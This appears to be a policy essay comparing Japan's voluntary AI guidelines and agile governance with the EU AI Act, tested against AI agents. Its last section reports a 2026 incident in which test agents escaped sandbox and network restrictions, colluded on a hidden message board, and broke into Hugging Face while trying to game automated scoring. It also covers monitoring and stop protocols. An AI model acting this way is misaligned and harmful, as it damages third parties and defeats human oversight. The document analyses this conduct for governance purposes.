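# Can iterative soft-law governance keep pace with AI agents? Japan's agile governance compared with the EU AI Act

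## What soft law, agile governance and AI agents are

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through voluntary guidelines. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) publish them jointly and revise them about once a year with companies, academics and consumer groups. Companies decide how far to follow the guidelines. The government calls its wider model agile governance, in which government, companies and civil society repeatedly evaluate and revise goals, rules and systems. The European Union (EU), by contrast, places binding duties on companies through the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024.

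AI agents, software that acts towards a goal instead of only answering questions, are the hard case for the Japanese model. *Fiscal 2025 Updates to the AI Guidelines for Business* (METI and MIC, 2026) lists the spread of agents and a growing number of cases in which AI risks had materialised among the reasons for the latest revision. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading AI developers each published accounts of further cases, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

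On 27 November 2026, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the country's AI law. The government wants to submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). One could read the bill as an admission that voluntary rules have failed, or as agile governance working as intended, since that model involves replacing instruments that prove too weak. Which reading is right depends on how well the voluntary rules have worked so far and what they were supposed to do.

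### Soft law and binding law

Soft law means guidelines, codes and principles that set expectations but carry no legal penalty. Binding law, also called hard law, means statutes and regulations whose breach has legal consequences, such as a fine or a ban on selling a product. Japan's main soft-law instrument for AI is MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business*, and the ministries describe the current edition, *Ver1.2* (2026), as "non-binding soft law". They say they chose this approach because statutes take time to make and enforce while AI changes quickly and in complicated ways, and because detailed obligations might hold back innovation. The ministries therefore state goals and leave the means to companies.

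Hard and soft law are more difficult to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is a statute, but it has no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, in substance addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers' Japanese-language newsletter *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026). The state can investigate a company and give it guidance, but the Act provides no further measures if the company ignores the guidance. In practice, the Act is closer to soft law than its form implies.

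Japan is not unusual in relying on soft law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The jurisdictions tend to cover the same topics. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of the four areas studied, which range from risk assessment to incident reporting. They differ in how much legal force their provisions have.

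Soft law can have an effect when other people give it force, as some in Japan already do. Government purchasing is the clearest case. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline for ministries that buy or use generative AI, and its drafters took the AI Guidelines for Business into account. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator lists *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* as non-binding. According to the Navigator's summary of the ministry guideline, it calls for a chief AI officer in each ministry, a risk assessment for each generative AI system, and the use of set check sheets in purchasing. A vendor that wants to sell to a ministry would find it hard to ignore those check sheets.

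Contracts work in a similar way. Companies told MIC and METI that they consult the guidelines when they write internal AI policies, draw up product checklists and prepare contracts for AI products and services, according to the ministries' draft *Handbook for Using the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). Once a customer copies an item from the guidelines into a contract, a supplier that ignores it is in breach of contract.

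The guidelines' weight in court is less settled. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent has to consider what a careful company would have done, and an official guideline is an obvious place to look. But in an August 2025 briefing for the first meeting of its *Study Group on Civil Liability in the Use of AI* (2025), METI wrote that the relation between the guidelines and liability was unclear, and that companies might neglect AI governance as a result. The following April, the ministry issued its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), which explains how existing liability law applies to AI.

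All of this depends on a buyer, business partner or judge choosing to use the guidelines. A company that sells to consumers on its own standard terms, and has not yet been taken to court over any harm, may never deal with anyone who does.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap between technology and the rules that govern it when the technology changes faster. The ministries' first argument for soft law is that statutes lag behind AI, which is a version of this problem. If speed were the only difficulty, officials could solve it by using instruments they can rewrite quickly.

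A second difficulty, which is older and harder to get around, is the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described it in the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must still be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold together. In the best-known passage, which appears in Edge's collection *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change "has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

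Unlike the pacing problem, which concerns speed, the Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge. A ministry that could pass a statute overnight would still not know what to put in it. Voluntary, revisable rules are a reasonable response to that ignorance, because a wrong guess in a guideline does little harm and can be corrected in next year's edition. Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct.

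However, Collingridge's account is about technology becoming expensive to change, and having a guideline that is easy to rewrite does not solve that problem. Suppose a company has spent two years connecting an agent to its accounts, suppliers and payroll. The ministries can take an afternoon to add a sentence about limiting the agent's access, but the company may need months to act on it, and may decide not to if the rule is voluntary. Revisable rules therefore help most if they are revised before companies have built much on the technology.

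### What an AI agent is

In version 1.2 the ministries define an AI agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". For office software, that environment consists of things like files, emails and databases. A footnote requires only "a certain degree of autonomy". On that reading, the term covers both an assistant that asks for permission before every payment and one that runs unattended for days, although the two carry very different risks. The ministries use a separate term, agentic AI, for systems that pursue a goal by using several agents.

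MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists an assistant for expense claims among the uses of AI, and this example shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. An employee who asks a chatbot how to claim a train fare gets a written answer and has a chance to notice any mistake before acting on it. The expense assistant obtains the voucher, makes the bookkeeping entry and reviews the application itself. If it misreads the fare, the mistake enters the accounts before anyone has looked at it, and may be repeated in a few hundred other claims.

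A person normally decides whether to act on a chatbot's output, which provides a check that nobody had to plan. An agent can act without that check, so someone has to design one and decide which actions need it. The same list includes an agent that runs a company's social media account, from posting to analysis. Without a check, it could publish statements in the company's name that nobody has reviewed.

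On 10 February 2026, one participant in METI's expert panel had no objection to mentioning AI agents but suggested leaving the definition and the specific risks to a later year, according to METI's minutes of the eighth meeting of its *AI Guidelines for Business Study Group* (2026). The ministries published a definition seven weeks later. This is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, since an early definition may turn out to be wrong, but waiting leaves companies to build agents without a shared idea of what the guidance covers.

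### The Japanese institutions and a timeline

METI and MIC write the guidelines, and METI also handles the guidance on liability. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across ministries, is in charge of the AI Promotion Act. It also hosts the working group that drafted the planned changes. *AI Law Review Considers Safety Duties and Penalty-Backed Orders for High-Performance AI* (2026), from the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, covers the group's meeting of 11 November 2026. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital systems, publishes the guideline on buying generative AI and is building a prototype agent to take over routine administrative work in the ministries.

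The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the technical body. The government set it up in February 2024 inside a public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, to study how to evaluate AI safety and to work on standards. It produces guides, tools and surveys. Its main guide for evaluators, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.20)* (2026), dates from July 2026.

Japan's voluntary approach is older than the current guidelines. Iino, a METI official, traced the earlier documents in the presentation *On the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)* (2024). The Cabinet Office's page about the AI Promotion Act lists the dates on which the Act took effect.

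| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | The Cabinet Office publishes the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, the basis for the later guidelines | Iino |
| August 2019 | MIC publishes guidelines on using AI, two years after its guidelines on developing it | Iino |
| January 2022 | METI publishes version 1.1 of its guidelines on AI governance | Iino |
| April 2024 | METI and MIC merge these three sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business | MIC and METI |
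| March 2025 | Version 1.1 of the merged guidelines appears | MIC and METI |
| May 2025 | The Diet enacts the AI Promotion Act | Jiji Press |
| 1 September 2025 | The Act comes fully into force | Cabinet Office |
| 19 December 2025 | The government's AI Strategic Headquarters adopts a further voluntary guideline under the Act | MIC and METI |
| 31 March 2026 | Version 1.2 appears, with the definition of an AI agent | MIC and METI |
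| 14 July 2026 | The cabinet adopts its second AI Basic Plan, which promises constant review of the rules, the Act included | One Asia Lawyers |
| 11 November 2026 | The Cabinet Office's working group discusses a draft with binding safety duties | Nihon Jiji Shimbun |
| 27 November 2026 | A government panel outlines the bill that would add penalties | Jiji Press |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the obvious comparison because it starts with legal duties rather than soft law. Some of these duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Most agents are built on such models. Providers have extra obligations for models that carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally requires developers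 to evaluate their models. But they also cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act and that enforcing it against the leading developers is politically fragile. If he is right, the Act also has a pacing problem.

### What "keeping pace" means

A government keeps pace with AI agents if it manages four things, and revising its rules or guidance is only one of them. People who praise soft law for keeping pace usually mean that officials can revise it quickly, which is too narrow a test.

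Governance has to notice new risks, preferably before they cause incidents. The evidence for this is whether officials learned of a problem with agents from their own experts and evaluators or from the news. Governance also has to change its rules in time, which depends on how fast companies put agents to work. A yearly revision might be quick enough for one use of agents and far too slow for another.

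Whether companies follow the rules is a separate question. For a voluntary guideline, answering it means finding out how many companies know about the guideline, how many apply it, and whether those that apply it are the ones whose agents could do serious damage. The question also applies to statutes, because a legal duty that nobody enforces may not change much.

Finally, some harm will occur whatever the rules are, and the government has to be able to correct it. It must establish what the agent did and who was responsible, stop the agent if it is still running, and get compensation to the people it hurt. The Japanese model relies heavily on this ability to correct harm because it requires so little in advance. It needs ministries and courts that can act after something has gone wrong, even when a company would rather not cooperate.

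## How agile governance is meant to work

Japan's reliance on correcting harm after it occurs goes back to a study group, mostly professors, lawyers and technology executives, that METI set up in 2019. The group developed the agile governance model in two METI reports, *Governance Innovation* (2020) and *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021). In January 2022 it added a shorter METI guide to applying the model. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who was then a METI official, led the project behind the first report and was lead author of the 2022 guide.

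The group wanted to know how to govern Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for a future in which sensors and software constantly collect data from the physical world and act on it. AI was only part of that subject. The group's examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and a bank's system that turns down loans without human involvement.

The group believes ordinary regulation suits a society that changes slowly, where people make the decisions and business stays inside national borders. A ministry there can write a code of conduct, inspect companies from time to time and punish violations. Software makes this approach less effective because rules go out of date, inspectors know far less than the companies they inspect, nobody can easily say who is to blame for an algorithm's decision, and the company responsible may be abroad. The group therefore set out to solve more than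 the pacing problem. It also wanted better ways to monitor companies and hold them to account, which revising guidelines faster would not provide.

### The cycle and its two loops

The group proposes a cycle that a ministry can apply to a law, a company to a product, or an industry association to a code. One example in the 2021 report is a company that runs an online marketplace.

The company first analyses its conditions and risks: the technology, the market, the law, and who could gain or lose from the service. It then sets goals, such as matching buyers with suitable sellers, protecting buyers' privacy and settling disputes quickly. These goals can conflict. For example, better matching may require more personal data. The company therefore has to balance its goals and be ready to justify the balance it chooses. The government also sets goals, which are a legal minimum for every company.

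The company then designs the system, which covers the organisation as well as the software. The marketplace might scan listings automatically for illegal goods, appoint a chief privacy officer, open an online complaints desk and publish the main factors behind its search rankings. During operation, the company monitors the results, in real time where it can, and tells the people affected what the risks are and how to get redress. It then evaluates whether the service met its goals. The group wanted auditors, users, outside experts and regulators to take part in this evaluation too. If the service fell short, the company improves the design and repeats the cycle.

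So far this is the plan-do-check-act routine familiar from business management. The group added an outer loop, in which the company or ministry reexamines the conditions and risks and asks whether its goals are still right. Suppose the marketplace protects privacy by removing names from its sales data, and a new technique lets outsiders work out who the buyers are. The marketplace would still pass an evaluation that only checked for names. It would have to reexamine the risks to see that the goal needs changing.

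The group set no timetable. In 2021 it noted that a round of agile software development usually takes between a week and a month, and that a round of governance would generally take longer. In the 2022 guide it added that basic values, such as those in the constitution, change slowly even under agile governance, and that the quick cycles apply to particular services, such as a drone system.

Because many bodies run the cycle at once, somebody has to divide the work between them, which the group calls "governance of governance". In one arrangement it describes, the law sets the required level of safety or fairness, and companies choose how to reach it. Customers and the public keep assessing the companies, and public and private bodies jointly build shared infrastructure. The division can change with how dangerous the activity is. The group accepted that the state may need to set detailed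 rules for nuclear power plants, where an accident could be extremely serious.

### From rules about conduct to rules about goals

The group wanted laws that set out what companies must achieve and let them choose how, whereas much regulation prescribes specific actions. Japan had already tried this in some areas. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, plants normally have to shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, according to the 2022 guide, a plant that uses technology such as real-time sensors and has an advanced risk management system can run for up to eight years without a shutdown, though it must still carry out inspections.

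The group argued in its 2020 report that goals like safety, privacy and fair competition last much longer than any technology. A law that prescribes a technology goes out of date with it and may keep a better one off the market. Setting a goal instead also lets officials ask more of a company whose failure would hurt many people than of one that poses little risk.

The group acknowledged that if a law states only a goal, officials gain discretion and companies cannot be sure what it forbids. It also said that companies without in-house experts may struggle to show that they comply, and that some companies will do too much to comply and others too little.

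Soft law was supposed to fill this gap. The government would bring together companies, users, engineers, academics and lawyers to write non-binding guidelines and technical standards that show how to reach the goal. A company could use another method if it explained how that method worked. The group called this "comply and explain", a play on the "comply or explain" rule in corporate governance, under which a company either follows a principle or explains why it doesn't.

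In this design, the guidelines sit under a law that sets out what companies must achieve. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business have no such AI law above them, only general laws on matters such as personal data and copyright. METI chose this deliberately. According to Habuka's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, METI concluded that binding requirements across all AI systems were unnecessary "at the moment" because AI was developing quickly and such rules could hold back innovation. The ministries still give these reasons for soft law.

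### Companies, markets, public opinion and the state

Companies have the central role in the model because they hold most of the information. They write many of the rules, monitor themselves and explain the results. To keep them honest, the group drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that markets, social norms and the design of technology regulate behaviour alongside the law.

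Markets discipline a company when its customers and investors can leave. However, the group admitted in the 2022 guide that users can rarely tell how a company processes their data, and that they may have no alternative to a dominant company. Social norms work through reviews, public criticism and whistleblowers. The group cited the former Facebook employee who in 2021 disclosed internal research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. That case also shows the weakness of relying on public opinion, since the public could not react to the research before it was disclosed.

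The state's job is to make these pressures work by bringing the parties together, enforcing competition and requiring or rewarding disclosure. For example, a Japanese law in force since 2021 requires large digital platforms to disclose their trading conditions, set up their own procedures for fair dealing and send METI an assessment of their own performance. The minister reviews the assessment with input from business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. The platforms must report, but they keep a good deal of freedom over how to run their business.

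### Liability, sanctions and cooperation

The group paired this freedom with tougher consequences when things go wrong. It argued that under conduct rules, a company's safest course is to comply formally and do nothing more. The group wanted companies to look for risks that no official had thought of, and expected them to do so only if they faced consequences for missing those risks.

In the 2021 report, the group therefore proposed extending strict liability, which it described as making a provider pay for the damage its product or service causes even if the provider was not careless and the product had no defect. Japan's existing product liability law does not cover intangible things such as algorithms. The group argued that strict liability would get victims compensated promptly and let providers estimate the likely cost of accidents and include it in their prices. This only works for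 risks that a provider can calculate. The group feared that strict liability for dangers even specialists could hardly anticipate would discourage companies from innovating, so it proposed sparing those that had taken precautions and cooperated after the accident.

The same report calls for sanctions "that companies will see as threats". Its examples are fines based on turnover, broader rules for punishing a company along with the employee at fault, and the loss of certificates if a court convicts the company. A footnote adds that the threatened sanctions should be serious enough to imperil the company. But the state would waive or greatly reduce them for companies that find a problem themselves, report it, help investigators and prevent it from happening again. In some areas, whistleblowers would receive money.

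The 2022 guide sets out the order in which these measures apply. Suppose a self-driving bus injures a pedestrian. If the operator refuses to cooperate, it faces prosecution, substantial fines and the loss of the bus's certification. If it cooperates, the outcome depends on whether it could have foreseen this kind of accident. For a foreseeable accident, it hands over what it knows and pays compensation. For an unforeseeable one, it assists the investigation and promises improvements, and prosecutors suspend the case under a deferred prosecution agreement as long as it keeps its word. A public fund compensates the pedestrian.

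Afterwards the authorities use the findings to revise the certification criteria and, if necessary, the law. An accident that nobody foresaw becomes a known risk, and the next operator would have to pay if it happened again. Enforcement is thus one of the main sources of information for the cycle, as well as a way to punish and compensate.

The group designed agile governance to give companies freedom beforehand and hold them strongly accountable afterwards, with binding goals and some disclosure duties in between. But the group could only propose these measures, and it described several of them as worth considering. It also noted in the 2020 report that deferred prosecution would require changes to Japanese criminal law. How much of the model Japan has adopted for AI is a separate question, but a country that adopted only the guidelines would leave out the binding goals, disclosure duties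 and strong accountability.

### Habuka's case for the model

Habuka has since become the main advocate of agile governance in English. In a 2025 CSIS interview, *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, Habuka said that in a complex and fast-changing world, the entire social system needs continuous, flexible updating. Habuka also claims that AI mostly amplifies existing risks. For example, a biased algorithm for assessing loans is a new way to treat borrowers unfairly, and Japan already has financial regulators. On this view, it makes more sense to update the rules for finance, medicine or road traffic than to write one law for all AI.

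CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, also by Habuka, draws the sharpest contrast with the EU. Under the EU AI Act, a company that provides a system the Act classes as high-risk breaks the law if it has no risk management system, even if its product has harmed nobody. Japan recommends much the same precautions, but enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. If officials do not yet know which precautions work, legally requiring particular ones may cost companies a lot without making anyone safer. Habuka's argument is strong where harm is small and quickly visible, but much weaker where the first harmful outcome is a disaster.

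Habuka also sees clear guidance as making responsible use of AI cheaper for start-ups, which often cannot afford a safety department. Following the guidance may also lower a company's risk in a civil lawsuit. In the same report, Habuka describes the AI Promotion Act as a national plan-do-check-act cycle in which the government adopts a plan, ministries and others carry it out, officials study cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and the government revises its policies accordingly.

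Such a cycle depends on companies being candid. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka warned that the government should not in principle collect information from companies to criticise them. Otherwise, companies that cooperate would be attacked for what they disclose, while those that refuse would escape scrutiny. This danger is real, but the study group wanted heavy penalties for refusing rather than a promise of gentle treatment, because without a penalty, a company with something to hide is still safest keeping quiet.

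Habuka helped write the reports and, by the time of the interview, had become head of the AI Governance Association, a group of nearly 100 companies, so this is not a neutral observer's account. These ties are no reason to dismiss the argument, but they do bear on the most common objection to the model.

### Objections in principle

One objection is that companies would end up governing themselves, because they know most about the technology, help to write the standards, and supply much of the evidence on whether the standards work. The study group recognised the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, in the part of its scheme most exposed to it. Under that part, a company pays for foreseeable accidents but may not have to pay for unforeseeable ones, so it has a strong incentive to claim that an accident was unforeseeable. In the 2021 report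 the group replied that the distinction would become clearer as cases accumulated and the parties shared what they had learned. This is plausible for traffic accidents, which are frequent and similar, but less so if each serious case is new.

The other reply is that users and citizens take part too, so companies do not decide alone. The group's own membership did not set a good example. By January 2022 its 37 members included people from NEC, Mercari and Airbnb Japan, but none whose listed affiliation was a consumer organisation or trade union. In a report for CSIS, Habuka makes a similar criticism of the Cabinet Office's AI Policy Study Group, calling its discussions closed and non-transparent.

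The problem extends beyond Japan. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), almost all Western approaches to regulating AI require or encourage companies to assess their own risks and plan how to manage them. Scholars call this management-based regulation or enforced self-regulation. A company that must answer to a regulator for its plan is in a different position from one that is only encouraged to write it. The group's sanctions would have made Japanese companies answerable to a regulator for their plans.

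Vague goals are also hard to apply. A duty to protect privacy gives a programmer very little guidance, and a company may learn what the duty means only when something has gone wrong. The group replied that guidelines would supply the detail. But it conceded that guidelines cannot fully keep up with technology either, and that they may hold back innovation just as regulations do if officials treat them as binding. Detailed guidance gives companies certainty at the expense of flexibility, even when it is soft law. In *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, a conference paper on four METI reports, Oberlaender finds unresolved trade-offs between legal certainty, adaptability and international harmonisation.

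Asking companies to explain themselves may not help much if the explanations are empty. The group cited a METI survey on Japan's corporate governance code, in which half of the responding companies were considering complying as far as possible instead of explaining. Another 28 percent said they complied only formally and had yet to put some measures into practice. The group took this as a reason to demand explanations from everyone, but it could equally mean that companies will treat explanations as paperwork too.

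Agile governance is also open to a democratic objection. If the Diet passes a law that names only the goals, unelected expert panels and companies largely decide what to do when those goals conflict, such as how much privacy to give up for convenience or how much safety for speed. The group acknowledged in the 2022 guide that public comments and requests for official documents had not given citizens enough influence over administration. As a remedy, it suggested online participation, which the city of Kakogawa introduced in 2020 with a platform already in use in Barcelona and Helsinki. Residents can say what they want from their city, but commenting on a technical standard for AI takes expertise and time that most people lack.

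Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor in the group, addressed the related worry about the rule of law in a column in the 2021 report. Inatani expected soft law and negotiated enforcement to become more important than statutes and court judgments, and concluded that the people who make soft law must be highly accountable and that enforcement must follow guaranteed procedures. Defenders of the model can add that slow legislation is not especially democratic either, because companies decide for themselves while parliament debates. This reply is fair, but it supports agile governance only if the public can see and challenge what the panels decide.

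### What the model needs in order to work

The cycle can improve the rules only if information reaches the people who revise them. Companies are the first to know when a product goes wrong, and they have reasons not to disclose it. The group therefore relied on leniency for companies that report problems and rewards for whistleblowers. It also suggested a shared database of accidents and near-misses, which could be built by requiring providers to carry insurance and having insurers pool what they learn from claims. An annual meeting with companies is a poor substitute for these measures if the companies mention only the problems they have already solved.

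Agile governance also requires that somebody notice the harm, and that the harm be reversible or at least small enough to bear. The group said that society must tolerate failures and learn from them. This is reasonable for a bad search ranking, which the company can correct the next day, but not for an accident at a nuclear plant, and the group made an exception there. Agile governance therefore needs a way to identify such exceptions before the first accident. It is also ill suited to harm that builds up unseen, because many people may have suffered by the time anyone evaluates the system. Japan's approach therefore depends a great deal on whether people can notice harm from AI agents and undo it in time.

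Victims and regulators must be able to hold someone responsible. Strict liability spares them from proving carelessness, but they still have to show which product or service caused the damage, and the company behind it has to be able to pay. When several companies' systems interact, even identifying the cause may be difficult. The group proposed insurance and public compensation for such cases. These would help the victim, but the company at fault has little reason to change unless the insurer or the state recovers the money from it.

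Finally, companies must face consequences for ignoring the guidance. The group's design relied on liability and sanctions. It added publicity and exclusion from public contracts, which can also affect foreign companies outside the state's jurisdiction. Japanese practice may create some of this pressure without a statute. A Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that it takes effect through sourcing, bidding and procurement. This is one person's account, and it applies more to companies that hope to sell to a ministry than to foreign developers that sell to consumers.

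## How AI agents test the assumptions of the model

Learning by trial and correction works for AI agents only if people notice when an agent does harm, can undo the harm or at least bear it, can establish which company was responsible, and can get that company to change. These conditions usually hold for chatbots, but agents vary much more. Some are easy to govern, while a few make all four conditions hard to meet.

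Much of the public evidence on agents comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026). The Index documents 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025, based on public documents, demos and developers' corrections, without testing how the agents behave. It excludes agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, and agents that companies use only in-house.

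### Which conditions agents strain

People have fewer chances to notice a mistake when an agent takes many actions between approvals. The chat assistants of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI generally carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, have more freedom, and users of two of the five in the Index cannot easily step in before the agent finishes. Business agents can run with even less attention. Once a company sets one up, an incoming email or a changed database record can start it without anyone watching.

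Some developers make their agents ask before risky steps, such as logging in or paying. This is a sensible compromise, but it only works for steps the developer recognised as risky in advance. For everything else, people depend on records of what the agent did. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action logs in ten of the 30 agents. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice that the user had reached a limit. Without detailed logs, a company that finds a wrong entry in its accounts in March may be unable to tell how many others the agent has made since January.

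Outsiders may not know they are dealing with an agent. The researchers found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30, and six agents present themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. A hotel that receives a strange booking from one of them would probably blame the customer, and the problem would never reach the officials who revise the guidelines.

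Whether people can undo an agent's mistake depends mostly on what the company has connected the agent to. If the agent only drafts payments, an accountant can delete a wrong one, but if it sends them, the company has to ask for its money back, and a fraudster will not return it. The company can recover deleted files only if it has a backup, and it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history once someone has read it in an email.

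A stop button is only a partial safeguard. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously had none. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once, so a company might hesitate to halt one that is misbehaving. Stopping an agent prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done. Irreversible actions therefore have to be checked before the agent takes them, and the Japanese model mostly leaves companies to decide on those checks.

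Responsibility is harder to establish because several companies usually control parts of the same agent. One develops the model, another sells the platform that turns it into an agent, and a customer configures and runs the agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers decide whether the agent needs approval before it acts. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributes. If the agent emails the wrong prices to 2,000 people, the fault could lie with the model, the platform or the customer's settings. Courts may have to decide who pays, but the companies also need to know which part to fix to prevent the same error.

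When agents deal with other agents, the combination can go wrong even if each agent works as its developer intended. MIC's *White Paper on Information and Communications* (2026) describes a trial at Rohto Pharmaceutical, announced in December 2025, in which several agents together help manage purchasing, stock and transport between factories and warehouses. If one agent overestimated demand, the others could order too much. Rohto could trace such an error through its own records. If its suppliers ran agents too, no single company would hold the whole record, and each could plausibly say that it had not foreseen the outcome. That defence matters because METI's study group proposed leniency for accidents that a company could not have foreseen.

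Finally, the company that can fix an agent may be outside Japan. Of the 30 agents in the Index, US companies developed 21, Chinese companies five, and companies in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands the rest. None came from Japan, though the Index draws mainly on English and Chinese documents and may have missed some Japanese agents. Japanese officials can usually reach the business that deployed an agent. They have less influence over a developer in California, especially one that sells to consumers online and does not need government contracts.

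Many uses of AI agents meet all of these conditions. Daikin, the air-conditioner maker, has an agent that checks video of a repair for missed steps and alerts the engineer by phone. Another, which Daikin built with Hitachi, suggests the cause of an equipment fault and a remedy. The retailer Aeon gives shop staff an assistant that answers questions about tax-free sales, deliveries and lost property. In each case a person on site decides what to do, a mistake is likely to show up soon, and the company that uses the tool is in Japan. Voluntary guidance that officials revise once a year is probably enough for uses like these.

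### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 is at the other extreme. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including one for internal research only, could find and exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and parts of OpenAI's own.

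METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. eSecurity Planet reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that the agents also used four accounts on four other public services.

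No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and, instead of giving up, looked for ways to fool the automated scoring. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version did not include the check they were trying to bypass. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on anyway, while others refused to take part.

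Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that review its security logs. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and data. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but could not work out whose agents were responsible.

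| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it, and the agents get around the new restrictions | OpenAI |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems | OpenAI |
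| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | METR |

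OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, but that was eleven days after the attack began, five days after the victim's own announcement, and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw signs of trouble. More detail came in late July, when Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added a seven-bullet update and promised more, according to Fortune (2026).

In early July, OpenAI treated the outage as a security fault, closed the known route and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or what it meant. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. In the study group's terms, OpenAI completed the inner loop of agile governance by repairing the system. It skipped the outer loop, in which it would have asked whether it had misjudged the risk,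 although the necessary information was already inside the company.

This was an internal test with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do something similar. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. Although this is OpenAI's own measurement, it is plausible that deployed products are much safer than the system tested. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and not everyone who runs them will add the same safeguards.

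### What a voluntary guideline could have changed

A guideline for developers to monitor internal tests as closely as other work, and to decide in advance who can stop a test, might have prevented the attack. Following it would have cost far less than the incident did. OpenAI already had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

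OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for tests of its stronger models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It announced these changes less than seven weeks after the attack. A ministry would have struggled to write such specific rules beforehand, or to revise them so quickly afterwards. This supports the study group's decision to give companies the central role.

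However, somebody would have had to write the guideline before the incident, and OpenAI would have had to follow it. The company already had an incident response plan, yet the early warnings did not lead to an adequate response. A Japanese guideline would also have needed to influence how an American company tests a model that it does not sell. Some of the security flaws were unknown to the companies that could have fixed them, so neither a guideline nor a statute could have listed them.

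A guideline also could have done little for Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in these tests and had no say in how OpenAI ran them. Government purchasing and contracts give Japan's guidelines some force, but these mechanisms protect the people who buy an AI system, not third parties whose computers an agent breaks into.

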